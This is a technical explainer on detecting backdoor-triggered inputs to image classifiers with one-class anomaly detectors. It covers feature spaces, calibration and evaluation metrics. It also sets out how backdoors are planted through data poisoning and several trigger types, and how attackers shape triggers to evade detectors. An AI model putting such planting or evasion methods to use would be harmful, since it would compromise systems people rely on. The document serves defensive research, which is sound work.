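# Choosing the feature space for out-of-distribution detection of backdoored inputs

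## Backdoored inputs and what a detector is given

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that has been trained or altered to give an output chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and to behave normally otherwise. An input that contains the trigger is a triggered input. One defence leaves the model unchanged and uses a detector that learns what clean inputs look like and flags any input that looks different. How well this works depends heavily on the representation in which the detector compares inputs, which may be the raw pixels or something computed from the model's internal workings.

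In the best-known example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find US traffic signs in road photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They added to the training data copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note superimposed, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

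A customer who tested this network on held-out photographs would find nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the sticker. Gu and colleagues found an even smaller loss of accuracy on clean images when they repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The output that the attacker wants, "speed limit" in this case, is the target label. Two numbers describe how an attacker installs a backdoor and how well it works. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it as

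poisoning rate = poisoned examples / (poisoned examples + clean examples).

Some papers divide by the size of the original training set instead, which makes little difference at 1% and a good deal at 50%. In a table of earlier work that Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compiled in *SoK*, the rates range from 0.5% to 50%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, backdoored a face-recognition system at a far lower rate, needing only about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models to compare such settings and found that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate.

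The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, since even a model with no backdoor would give those the target label.

### What triggers change in the image

The yellow square is a patch trigger. If x is the image, p the pattern and m a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is, pixel by pixel,

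x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

A patch changes only the pixels inside its mask and is usually small. One set of experiments in *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) used squares 3, 5 and 8 pixels wide, the largest of which covers about 6% of a 32-by-32 image. A patch may sit in an empty corner or on top of the object.

A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed a key pattern k, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into each photograph:

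x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x.

An attacker can use a low blend ratio α in the training data, where someone might notice the trigger, and a higher one at run time to increase the success rate. The triggered inputs that reach a detector may therefore be more conspicuous than the poisoned training images. A similar method, the additive trigger, adds a fixed pattern of small changes δ to the input, giving x′ = x + δ. Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case that hides the pattern in the least significant bit of each pixel, so that no brightness value changes by more than one step out of 255. With 4% of the training data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 96.6% of the time.

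Patch triggers add sharp edges to an image, and noise triggers add abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Both produce high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid variation across the image, which natural photographs contain little of. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) set out to make triggers without this trace. Blurring existing triggers with a low-pass filter lowered the attack success rate too much, so they used optimisation to search for a pattern that is both effective and free of high frequencies. The result is a smooth trigger, an additive pattern whose values change gradually across the image.

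An attacker can run an image through an Instagram-style filter and use the altered colouring, rather than an added pattern, as the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) shows a synthetic stop sign before and after the Kelvin filter, which shifts the sky, the road and the inside of the sign towards the same greens, browns and oranges. The filter alters every feature of the underlying image (*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, 2021), so a defender cannot remove the trigger by cutting out one region.

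Warping moves an image's existing pixels instead of recolouring them. In *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the attacker draws random displacements on a coarse 4-by-4 grid, scales them down, interpolates between them to get a smooth field over the whole image, and then bends every triggered image by that same field. In a test with human inspectors, people misjudged 28.0% of the images in the warping condition, against at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. The attacker has to avoid warps such as simple shifts of perspective, because a camera produces them whenever it moves and clean photographs would then set off the backdoor by accident. For the same reason, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put their bright pixel was dark in every clean digit.

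All of these triggers apply one fixed recipe to every image, whereas dynamic triggers vary. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained models to respond to patches with randomly drawn contents at varying locations, all leading to the same target label. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, made the trigger input-specific. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce a separate pattern for each image, and trained the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. Matching patterns activated the backdoor almost every time. With mismatched patterns, the classifier still gave the correct label for 88.2% of everyday objects in the CIFAR-10 image set and 96.8% of German traffic signs. This defeats the obvious check of cutting a suspicious pattern out of one image, pasting it onto clean ones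 and seeing whether their labels change.

Clean-label poisoning is a way of preparing the training data, though it is often listed as a type of trigger. In the original attack, a poisoned stop sign is labelled "speed limit", which anyone reading through the data could notice. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who takes images that do belong to the target class, perturbs them slightly so that their content is harder to classify, and adds the trigger. The labels are correct, and the model learns to rely on the trigger because it is the easier cue. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) covers another version, in which the attacker modifies target-class images so that their internal representations lie close to those of triggered images. Neither version requires access to the labelling. The trigger may still be an ordinary patch at run time, so whether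 the poisoned training images were correctly labelled matters much more to someone inspecting the training data than to someone inspecting inputs.

### Who plants the backdoor

Some attackers can only poison data. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the attacker releases doctored images on the internet and waits for somebody to collect them. Chen and colleagues showed that such an attacker needs no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training data. This attacker can use patches, blends and randomly drawn dynamic triggers.

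Other attackers control the training itself, typically because the victim has outsourced it or downloaded a finished model. They can choose the loss function, rearrange the training examples or set weights by hand, as long as the model passes the customer's final accuracy check. The warping and input-specific attacks both assume this much control. When Nguyen and Tran tried the warping attack with ordinary poisoning, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp, and an existing defence caught it. They then warped 10% of the training images with the chosen field and gave them the target label, and warped another 20% with randomly disturbed versions of the field but kept their true labels. This forced the network to respond to that specific warp.

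Salem and colleagues note that an attacker who controls training can also add a term to the trigger generator's loss to evade a known detector. Other attackers do not interfere with training at all. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks that edit the weights of a published model or flip single bits in a device's memory. Even careful inspection of the training data would not reveal either.

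### What the defender has

Kiourti and colleagues describe what someone defending a deployed image classifier usually has and knows. The defender has a clean set, the small collection of trigger-free images that any customer needs to check a model's accuracy. The defender can often also inspect the model's weights and intermediate values, but has no triggered images to learn from and does not know the type of trigger or the target label.

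Without triggered examples, the defender can't take the most natural approach, which is to train a supervised classifier to separate clean from triggered images. The defender could invent some triggers, as Zeng and colleagues did by pasting random blocks, noise, shadows and faint copies of other images onto clean ones. But a detector trained on these depends on how well the defender's guesses cover what the attacker actually did. The alternative is a one-class detector, which is fitted only to clean examples and flags whatever falls outside them.

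Besides flagging inputs at run time, "backdoor detection" can mean scanning a model or cleaning a training set. Scanning a model means deciding, before anyone uses it, whether it contains a backdoor. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images, and it treats an abnormally small patch as a sign of tampering. Cleaning a training set means finding the poisoned examples before or during training, which is impossible for a customer who receives only the finished model. Run-time detection judges each input, so a suspect model can stay in service. It adds computation to every prediction, and Guo and colleagues observe that a detector in a self-driving car has to decide in time for the car to act.

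Run-time detection can be online, judging each input alone as it arrives, or offline, judging a whole batch of test inputs together. Kiourti and colleagues use "offline" differently, for any defence that runs before deployment, including model scanning.

### A stop sign that is still a stop sign

Out-of-distribution detection is the established problem of flagging inputs that look unlike the training data. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) formally states the usual formulation, in which outliers belong to classes that do not occur in the normal data. If the known labels are 1 to K, every outlier has a label above K. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might receive a photograph of a dog. None of its labels covers a dog, so a detector can succeed by detecting the change in meaning.

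A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. Its correct label is one of the K, and a human driver would stop. The image differs from a clean one in the added trigger, perhaps a few dozen pixels, and in how the model uses that trigger. A detector that has learned to summarise what an image depicts and discard incidental detail may therefore discard the evidence too. The face-recognition attack of Chen and colleagues shows the difficulty more clearly, because one of its triggers is a particular pair of reading glasses. A person wearing glasses is an ordinary sight. Only the backdoored model responds to that pair differently, and another pair does not set off the backdoor.

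"Out-of-distribution" therefore means unlikely under the distribution of clean data, as measured in a given feature space. A feature space is the representation the detector works on, defined by a map φ that turns each input x into a vector φ(x). The detector receives only φ(x). If φ gives nearly the same vector to a clean image and its triggered copy, no threshold or statistical method applied afterwards will separate them.

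Four families of feature space account for most of the work on images.

- **Pixels.** The vector is the image itself, or a fixed transformation of it such as its frequency spectrum. The model plays no part.
- **Attributions.** An attribution map gives each pixel, or each hidden feature, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For the stop sign, the question is whether the score sits on the lettering or on the sticker.
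- **Hidden activations.** These are the values that a network computes in its intermediate layers. In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, an image of 784 pixels becomes 512 numbers in the first fully connected layer.
- **Responses to change.** The defender alters the input or the weights a little and records how the output moves. STRIP, a detector that Nguyen and Tran tested their attack against, superimposes clean images on the input and measures whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant.

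A defender's access to the model can limit the choice of feature space. Hidden activations require access to the model's internals, and so do attribution methods that follow gradients through the network. A defender who can only query the model and read its outputs is limited to the input pixels and the model's responses to changes in the input.

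## How one-class detectors turn features into alarms

To build a one-class detector, the defender computes a feature vector z = φ(x) for every image in the clean set, then fits the detector to most of these vectors and uses the rest to choose a threshold. The detector scores how anomalous each new input's vector is and raises an alarm if the score is beyond the threshold. The standard detectors differ in what they assume about the shape of the clean data, and almost all depend on the scale of the features.

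### The one-class SVM

A support vector machine (SVM) normally learns a boundary between two labelled classes. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues adapted it to data from a single class. Their method looks for a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution will fall outside it with probability at most ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses beforehand.

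A close relative of this method is easier to picture. Support vector data description, which Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018), in *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, explain in detail, fits the smallest sphere that holds most of the data:

minimise R² + C · Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖zᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here a is the centre of the sphere, R is its radius, and ξᵢ measures how far training point i sticks out. The constant C sets the price of leaving points outside. The one-class SVM replaces the sphere with a flat boundary and pushes it as far from the origin as the data allow:

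minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) · Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · ψ(zᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The vector w gives the direction of the boundary, ρ its offset, and n the number of training points. The function ψ maps each feature vector into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one among the original features. Nobody has to compute ψ, because the solution needs only the inner product of each pair of mapped points. A kernel function supplies that directly, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

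k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²).

The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that, with this kernel, the sphere and the flat boundary give the same detector.

Solving the problem gives each training point a weight αᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For a new vector z the detector computes

g(z) = Σ αᵢ · k(zᵢ, z)

and raises an alarm if g(z) < ρ. The score is therefore a weighted average of the new input's similarity to clean examples. Only points with a positive weight, the support vectors, contribute to it.

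The parameter ν caps each weight αᵢ at 1/(νn), and every training point outside the boundary has exactly that weight. Because the weights add up to 1, at most νn points can be outside, and at least νn points must have nonzero weight, making them support vectors. With 1,000 clean images and ν = 0.05, the fitted boundary leaves out at most 50 images and has at least 50 support vectors.

A defender would normally choose a small ν, because clean images outside the boundary are false alarms. Kiourti and colleagues chose 0.7, with γ = 0.2, and relied on a second test to discard most of the resulting false alarms.

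The other setting, γ, controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. A large γ gives a narrow kernel and a boundary that wraps tightly around individual training points. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which the detector reports too many anomalies. A small γ gives a wide kernel and a smooth boundary that can enclose many anomalies along with the clean data.

### Distance from a centre, distance from neighbours

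The Mahalanobis distance summarises the clean vectors by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a new vector is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The Mahalanobis score is a squared distance from the mean that gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean data vary little. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from a mean of (0, 0), but their Mahalanobis scores are about 1.05 and 20, because clean data almost never have one feature high and the other low.

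The score works best when the clean data form a single elliptical cloud, as Gaussian data do. Classifier features often form one cluster per label instead. If clean vectors gather around −5 and +5 along some direction, their mean is at 0, in the empty space between the clusters. An input that lands at that mean gets the lowest possible score. The usual remedy is to fit a separate mean for each label.

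Inverting Σ causes a more practical difficulty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors on the features of backdoored models, using ten clean images per class. For two of their twelve attacks, both on German traffic signs, the detectors based on Gaussian assumptions failed with an error because the features depended on one another. This is hard to avoid with small clean sets. Ten classes with ten images each give 100 vectors, and a covariance matrix estimated from them has variance in at most 99 directions. With 512 features, at least 413 directions have no estimated variance, so the matrix has no inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ makes it invertible, but the scores then depend partly on that constant.

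A nearest-neighbour detector scores a new input by its distance to the closest clean vector. Using the k-th closest instead makes the score less sensitive to a single stray example. The method doesn't estimate a centre or covariance, so the clean data can have any shape, including several clusters or a long curve. It does assume that the clean set is dense enough for an ordinary new image to have a close neighbour, and that one distance threshold works everywhere.

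The local outlier factor drops the second assumption. It divides the density of clean data around the new point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. A ratio near 1 is normal, and a much larger ratio marks an outlier. Suppose clean images of one traffic sign look much the same and lie about 0.1 apart, while images of another lie about 5 apart. A distance threshold loose enough to accept most clean images of the second sign would also accept an input at a distance of 1 from the tight cluster, but that input's local outlier factor would be around 10.

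No detector is best on every data set. On small tabular data sets with between a few and a few dozen features, Fu and colleagues reported average AUROCs (a measure of ranking quality, defined below) of 96% for a Gaussian model, 93% for nearest neighbours, 89% for the local outlier factor and 79% for the one-class SVM. The SVM's results had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so it worked well on some tasks and very badly on others.

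### Scale is part of the feature space

The Gaussian kernel multiplies squared distance by γ, so the effect of a given γ depends on the scale of the features. With γ = 0.2, two vectors at a squared distance of 1 have a similarity of exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. At a squared distance of 100, the similarity is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

If the SVM is trained on 1,000 clean images in a feature space where every pair is at a squared distance of about 100, each image is similar to itself and to practically nothing else. The SVM gives each image a weight of about 0.001. The threshold ρ is also near 0.001, because each training image gets about that score from its similarity of 1 to itself. A new clean image has no such match, so its score is about 2 in a billion, roughly half a million times lower than the threshold. The detector flags it, as it would any other new image. A defender who set ν to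 0.05 might have expected a false-positive rate of around 5%, but ν limits only the share of training points outside the boundary. The same settings could work well in a second feature space where typical squared distances are near 1.

A change of units alone can move a detector from one situation to the other. Software stores pixel brightness as a number from 0 to 1 or as an integer from 0 to 255. Switching from the first format to the second multiplies every squared distance by 65,025 without changing the picture.

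A good γ can be far from 0.2. *NovelCraft* (2022), a novelty-detection benchmark, reports a one-class SVM fitted to 4,096 features from an image classifier, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A grid search chose ν = 0.8 and γ = 0.00001, which is 20,000 times smaller than 0.2. The largest possible squared distance in that space is 4,096, so any two images have a similarity of at least about 0.96. When all similarities are this close to 1, the kernel is almost linear in squared distance, and the SVM ranks inputs almost entirely by their distance from a weighted average of the clean data. On a variant of the data set, the same search chose a γ about 180 times larger.

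That search picked the settings with the best AUROC on a validation set, which requires examples of anomalies. Someone defending against an unknown trigger has none and has to set γ from clean data alone. One common rule, which *Using A One-Class SVM To Optimize Transit Detection* (2024) applies, is

γ = 1 / (number of features × variance of the data).

The rule for setting the kernel parameter γ ties the kernel to the scale of the feature space. For d independent features with variance 1, two random clean vectors have an average squared distance of 2d. The rule sets γ to 1/d, so their similarity is about exp(−2), or 0.14, regardless of the number of features.

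Chaudhuri and colleagues compare more elaborate rules for choosing the kernel width. One makes each training point as similar as possible to its nearest neighbour and as dissimilar as possible to its farthest. Others generate artificial outliers just beyond the edge of the clean data and tune the detector to separate the two. Their own rule picks the width at which a few representative points improve fastest as a summary of the training set. They warn that choosing a width without labelled anomalies is extremely difficult and that their rule may fail on some kinds of data.

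A single γ also cannot correct for features that differ in scale from one another. If one feature ranges over thousands and another between 0 and 1, distances reflect almost nothing but the first. Standardising removes the difference by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the clean set. Whitening goes further and removes correlations too:

z* = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ).

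After whitening, all features have variance 1 and no two are correlated. Ordinary distance from the origin in the whitened space equals Mahalanobis distance in the original one. In the earlier example, whitening stretches the direction in which one feature rises as the other falls and shrinks the direction in which they rise together, so (1, −1) is then more than four times as far from the centre as (1, 1).

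These steps change which triggers a detector can find. Gu and colleagues put their single bright pixel in a corner that was dark in every clean digit. In raw brightness values, that pixel adds at most 1 to a squared distance, and ordinary differences in handwriting can easily add more. The pixel's standard deviation across clean digits is close to 0, so standardising greatly magnifies the change and makes the trigger obvious. It also magnifies sensor noise or a speck of dust in that corner. In choosing how to scale the features, the defender therefore decides which differences matter before fitting any detector.

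### Setting the threshold on held-out images

A detector's scores on its own training images are a poor guide to the threshold, as the isolated images above showed, so the defender needs clean images that were not used to fit the detector. The simplest method is to score these calibration images and set the threshold at, say, their 99th percentile, so that about 1% of clean inputs will trigger an alarm.

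Conformal calibration is a version of this with an exact guarantee. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard form. Let s(z) be an anomaly score, larger for more unusual inputs. For the SVM it could be ρ − g(z). With m calibration images, the p-value of a new input is

p(z) = (1 + number of calibration images scoring at least s(z)) / (m + 1).

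If 3 of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. The defender picks a tolerated false-positive rate α and flags every input with p(z) ≤ α.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Assume the new input is clean and exchangeable with the m calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the m + 1 images is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of landing in the top α share is at most α. The argument makes no assumption about the detector, so a detector with a bad feature space still has the guaranteed false-positive rate but misses the triggered inputs.

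The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), which occurs when the new input scores higher than every calibration image. A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 calibration images, in addition to those used for fitting. A defender with 100 clean images could not get the rate below about 1%, even by using them all for calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to use a small clean set for both fitting and calibration, such as fitting the detector several times and scoring each image with a version that was not trained on it. These methods give finer p-values, but their guarantees are weaker or only approximate.

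Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that even the exact guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn, so a defender with an unlucky set can have a higher false-positive rate than the target. With 999 calibration images and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The true false-positive rate will exceed 0.2%, twice the target, whenever none of the 999 images comes from the most anomalous 0.2% of clean data, which has a probability of 0.998 to the power 999, or about 14%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of defenders, such as 90%, but sometimes detect fewer outliers.

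Exchangeability can also easily fail in deployment. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses conformal thresholds to monitor a system and notes that the guarantee may not hold when the environment changes, operators behave differently or hardware ages. Similarly, if a traffic-sign detector were calibrated on summer photographs, snow would change the clean images, and the false-positive rate could rise well above α without any attack.

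### How many alarms are true

The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random triggered input scores as more anomalous than a random clean one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores separate the two no better than chance.

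An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. Fu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.05 for the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet photographs with an invisible, input-specific trigger. Flipping the sign of the score would have raised the AUROC to 0.95, but a defender who has never seen a triggered input would not know to flip it.

AUROC weights all parts of the ROC curve equally, including parts that no defender would use. Suppose one detector places every triggered input exactly at the 95th percentile of clean scores. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at an FPR of 0.1% it detects nothing. A second detector scores 80% of triggered inputs above all clean inputs and scatters the rest at random among the clean scores. Its AUROC is only 0.90, but at the same FPR it detects at least 80% of triggered inputs.

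Low false-positive rates matter because triggered inputs are likely to be rare. Kiourti and colleagues report an average true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 15.5% for triggers that stay the same on every image. Suppose a system with these rates receives 10,000 inputs, of which 10 carry a trigger. It flags about 10 triggered inputs and about 1,550 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 150 alarms is correct.

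In general, if π is the share of inputs that are triggered, the share of alarms that are true is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

With π = 0.001 and a TPR of 97%, the FPR must be no higher than about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true, and about 0.01% for nine in ten to be true. Raising the TPR to 100% would barely change either limit.

Whether a 15.5% false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. It may be acceptable if a flagged image only goes through a slower second check. But a car that brakes or hands control to the driver at about one in six clean signs would be unusable.

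A defender who can wait for a batch of inputs can directly control the share of flagged inputs that are clean. *Beyond Validity* (2026) calls this share the false discovery proportion and its expected value the false discovery rate. The standard way to limit the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues apply to conformal p-values. For a tolerated false discovery rate α, the procedure sorts the p-values of N inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/N, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

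The procedure also determines how much clean data the defender needs for the batch of 10,000. Flagging 20 inputs at a false discovery rate of 50% requires p-values of at most 20 × 0.5 / 10,000, or 0.001, which is the smallest value 999 calibration images can produce. Flagging 11 inputs at a rate of 10% requires p-values of at most 0.00011, and therefore more than 9,000 calibration images. With fewer images, the procedure may flag nothing, even if the triggered inputs have the highest scores in the batch.

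### Why published rates are hard to compare

A "detection rate" for the same trigger can mean different things in different papers, depending on how the threshold was set. Some researchers set it in advance using clean data, as a defender would have to, while others choose it after seeing how the triggered inputs score. Fu and colleagues report the detection rate at the threshold that passes 95% of clean test images, which at least compares all detectors at the same 5% false-positive rate. They also tuned the competing methods' settings for the best performance on each attack. This favored the competing methods, but a defender couldn't do it without triggered examples.

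Averages can mislead even when all detectors use the same threshold rule. In the same experiments, the Mahalanobis score has an average detection rate of 57%, against 89% for the researchers' own detector, but the 89% covers all twelve attacks while the 57% leaves out two on which the Mahalanobis method crashed. Several entries for other competing methods combine a detection rate of 100% at a 5% FPR with an AUROC of 50%. These numbers can't describe the same ROC curve, since a detector with that detection rate has an AUROC of at least 95%. Tied scores are a likely cause, because if most inputs get the same score, no threshold passes exactly 95% of the clean ones.

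Triggered inputs that fail to activate the backdoor can also make detection rates misleading. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad et al., 2025) reports that, with no defence in place, warping triggers succeeded on only 34% to 48% of CIFAR-100 images, depending on the network architecture, compared with 97% to 99% for patch triggers. When a warped image still gets its correct label, a detector that relies on the model's abnormal behaviour may have nothing to detect. If every warped image counts as a positive, such a detector could have a TPR below 50% even if it caught all the successful attacks. A pixel-based detector would not have this problem. Kiourti and colleagues largely avoided it by keeping only models with an attack success rate of about 90% or more, so their results do not cover weaker backdoors.

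The share of alarms that are true depends on the proportion of triggered inputs in the test set, while TPR, FPR and AUROC do not. With a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 15.5%, 86% of alarms are true on a test set that is half triggered, compared with 0.6% in the batch of 10,000. Balanced test sets also inflate accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve, the latter of which Fu and colleagues report for their balanced test sets.

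A detector that judges a batch offline has information it would not have online. In an ordinary out-of-distribution test, Fu and colleagues treated one class of CIFAR-10 images as normal and the other nine as outliers. Working on raw images one at a time, their detector had an average AUROC of 68%. This rose to 96% when the detector used features from a pretrained network and subtracted from each input the average of 100 unlabelled images drawn from the mixed test data. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed. But about nine in ten of those 100 images would have been outliers, so their average contained a lot of information about the outliers. In a stream with one triggered input per thousand, a sample of 100 would usually contain no triggered inputs.

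Most papers measure the false-positive rate on clean images from the same data set as the detector's clean training images. In deployment, a detector trained to flag anything unusual will also flag clean images that differ because of fog, a new camera or a redesigned sign, so the published rate is a best case.

### What a review of 183 defences found

Abad and colleagues examined how researchers test backdoor defences in 183 papers. Of these, 181 appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences, and the other two introduced STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which researchers often use for comparison. About 73% of the papers used MNIST digits or the small CIFAR-10 images, and only about 20% used the much larger ImageNet-1K. Most of the attacks tested were visible patches or blends with changed labels, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. Researchers tested about 58% of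 the defences against an attacker who knew of the defence and tried to evade it. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time.

The choice of metrics was just as uneven. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported accuracy on clean inputs. Unless harm to clean inputs is measured, a detector that flags everything would look perfect. Most papers also didn't report how the defence affects a model with no backdoor. This omission is serious for run-time detection because a cautious user would run a detector on many models that turn out to be harmless.

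The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Methods that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet. I-BAU, a defence that alters the model's weights, kept the average attack success rate on ImageNet below 5%, but clean accuracy fell to 1% or 2%. Only one method, which selects clean training data before training begins, kept accuracy high and attack success near zero on ImageNet.

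Two of the 15 defences, SCALE-UP and BadExpert, flag inputs at run time. On ImageNet with SCALE-UP, 79% to nearly 100% of triggered inputs still received the target label, depending on the poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was about 20% even when the model had no backdoor, compared with 58% to 82% for undefended networks. This suggests the detector was rejecting most clean images. BadExpert preserved accuracy, at about 77%, but left an attack success rate of 57% to 69%.

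These figures can't be converted into a TPR and an FPR. The attack success rate after filtering is low if the detector caught the triggered inputs, but also if the backdoor never worked on them. Clean accuracy after filtering is lowered by both false alarms and the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The results still show that both methods were far from usable on ImageNet with the settings tested, but not whether a different threshold would have made them usable.

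That question matters because Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably understated how well several methods work. They also found that most of the original papers had chosen their settings by experiment and gave no clear procedure for new situations. When one experiment was repeated ten times, with a patch trigger and 0.5% of the training data poisoned, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. A defender with a suspect model and a small clean set is in much the same position as Abad and colleagues were. Without triggered inputs to tune on, the defender has to use the defaults or derive new settings from clean data.

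## Why an input can be normal in one representation and anomalous in another

The natural way for a one-class detector to define an unlikely input is by low probability density, meaning that few clean images fall near it. But density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the data. Two defenders who use different coordinates can therefore disagree about which inputs are rare, even if they have the same unlimited supply of clean images and estimate the density perfectly.

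### Density changes with the coordinates

Probability density is probability per unit of volume. A change of coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others, so the same probability fills a different volume. If f is a smooth, invertible transformation and z = f(x), the density in the new coordinates is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|.

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume there. Suppose a pixel's brightness u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the camera stores v = √u instead, the density of v is 2v, so a stored value of 0.05 has density 0.1 and a stored value of 0.95 has density 1.9. A detector that flags low density would start flagging dark pixels, even though the scene is the same.

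Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density-based detection by analogy with classification. A perfect classifier for photographs can also classify any invertible encoding of them, by decoding first. They hold that being an outlier is likewise a property of the thing photographed, so with unlimited data and model capacity, a detection method should reach the same verdict in every invertible encoding, which density-based methods don't.

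Their simplest counterexample maps the data through its own cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the share of clean data at or below x. The derivative of F is the density p_X, so the formula above divides p_X(x) by itself and gives a density of 1 everywhere. If a feature follows a standard Gaussian distribution, a value 4 standard deviations above the mean is extremely rare, but F maps it to about 0.99997, where the density is the same as at 0.5, the point to which F maps the mean. The construction extends to several features by mapping each one through its cumulative distribution given the features before it. Clean data then fill a cube evenly, so regions of the same size are equally likely.

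Le Lan and Dinh also prove that transforming a single coordinate can give the points almost any densities, including ones that reverse their original ranking. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A defender who trains a network to produce features with a standard Gaussian distribution therefore has no guarantee that outliers will be far from the centre.

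A density model can also miss visible anomalies when it works on ordinary pixel values. In another of their examples, nearly all pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer. But the near-black colours occupy 1,000 times as much volume in colour space as the white ones, so both have about the same density. A perfect density model therefore passes the white pixels and flags only the dark grey ones.

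Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested how a change of coordinates affects anomaly detectors. They drew clean data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 1, in each of two dimensions. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses an input and scores it by its reconstruction error, and a normalizing flow, a network that estimates density directly. Both performed reasonably well on the original data but failed after the researchers applied the cumulative distribution function to it. After a different transformation, both tended to rank anomalies as more normal than clean data.

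Those transformations were contrived, but the researchers also used simulated particle collisions, for which physicists routinely record either a mass or its logarithm. They selected the 1% of events with the lowest estimated density on each scale. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

An invertible linear transformation scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves the ranking of inputs by density. It also leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged if the covariance is re-estimated afterward. Changing the brightness scale can still ruin a one-class SVM, but only because its kernel width is fixed.

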